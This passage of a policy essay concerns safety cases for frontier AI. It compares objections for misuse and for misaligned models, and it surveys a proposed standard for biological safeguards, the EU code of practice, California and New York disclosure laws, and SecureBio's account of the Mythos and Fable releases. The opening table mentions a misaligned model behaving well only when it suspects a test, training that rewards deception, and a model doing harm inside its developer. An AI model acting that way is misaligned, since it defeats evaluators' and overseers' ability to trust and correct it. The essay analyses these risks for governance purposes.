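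Several of these objections are stronger for misaligned models than for misuse, and the two kinds of case should not share a verdict.

| Objection | For misuse | For misaligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to argue that a dangerous model is safe | Weaker, because human testers can stand in for human attackers | Strong, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test |
| Developers neglect hazard analysis | Applies, though past attacks and weapons programmes suggest many of the routes | Applies more, because researchers disagree about what should count as a hazard |
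| Developers ignore the system's early life | Applies to data filtering and weight security | Applies to any training that might reward deception |
| Blocking releases comes too late | Applies mainly to stolen models and malicious insiders | Strong, because a model could do harm inside the company |
| Commercial pressure weakens the review | Applies | Applies |

Westover's stopgap also addresses a problem other than misuse. A ban on using new models for AI research would slow the arrival of more dangerous ones, but it would not stop a novice from asking a public model for help with a weapon. That model's developer would still need an argument that its mitigations are good enough.

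### A common standard for biological safeguards

An agreed way to measure mitigations would leave auditors less room for unprincipled judgements. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, GovAI makes seven recommendations for such a standard. They respond to the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models and deployments, and how much stronger they should become as models become more capable.

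The first gap corresponds to the vague word "low" in Anthropic's conclusion. To close it, developers would have to report results in the same unit, such as the hours or dollars an attacker needs for a universal jailbreak. To compare models, they would also need to use the same harmful requests, the same grading and equally skilled testers, since a difference in any of these could be mistaken for a difference in safety. The formula for the pass mark in the model sketch is one possible way to set how safeguards should strengthen, but developers would first have to agree on T.

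A standard could also do harm if companies treated it as the whole argument. The York researchers object to turning safety cases into hard rules, because the method is meant to let a company argue from its own circumstances. Yet they favour industry standards for particular hazards, like those that carmakers use. These positions are compatible if the standard covers how to run and report the tests, and developers explain why the results make their particular release safe. For example, a model with public weights and one behind identity checks could have the same jailbreak score but need very different arguments.

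### Who can demand a safety case

AI developers do not need a regulator to accept a safety case before they release a model, as operators of offshore platforms in Britain need the Health and Safety Executive to do before they can operate. The closest equivalent is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models before putting it on the market. They have to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The risks include chemical, biological and cyber misuse. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers and restrict their models under the AI Act, but developers do not need its approval before a release.

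American states mainly require disclosure. California's SB-53 makes large developers publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of outside evaluators' role in it. New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. A developer could satisfy these rules with either a safety case or a less structured report.

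The US federal government has so far intervened case by case. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes how officials improvised when Anthropic released Fable, raising their doubts about its safeguards through informal channels. SecureBio considers the earlier restricted release of Mythos Preview a success, but says it depended on a single company choosing to act responsibly. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate.
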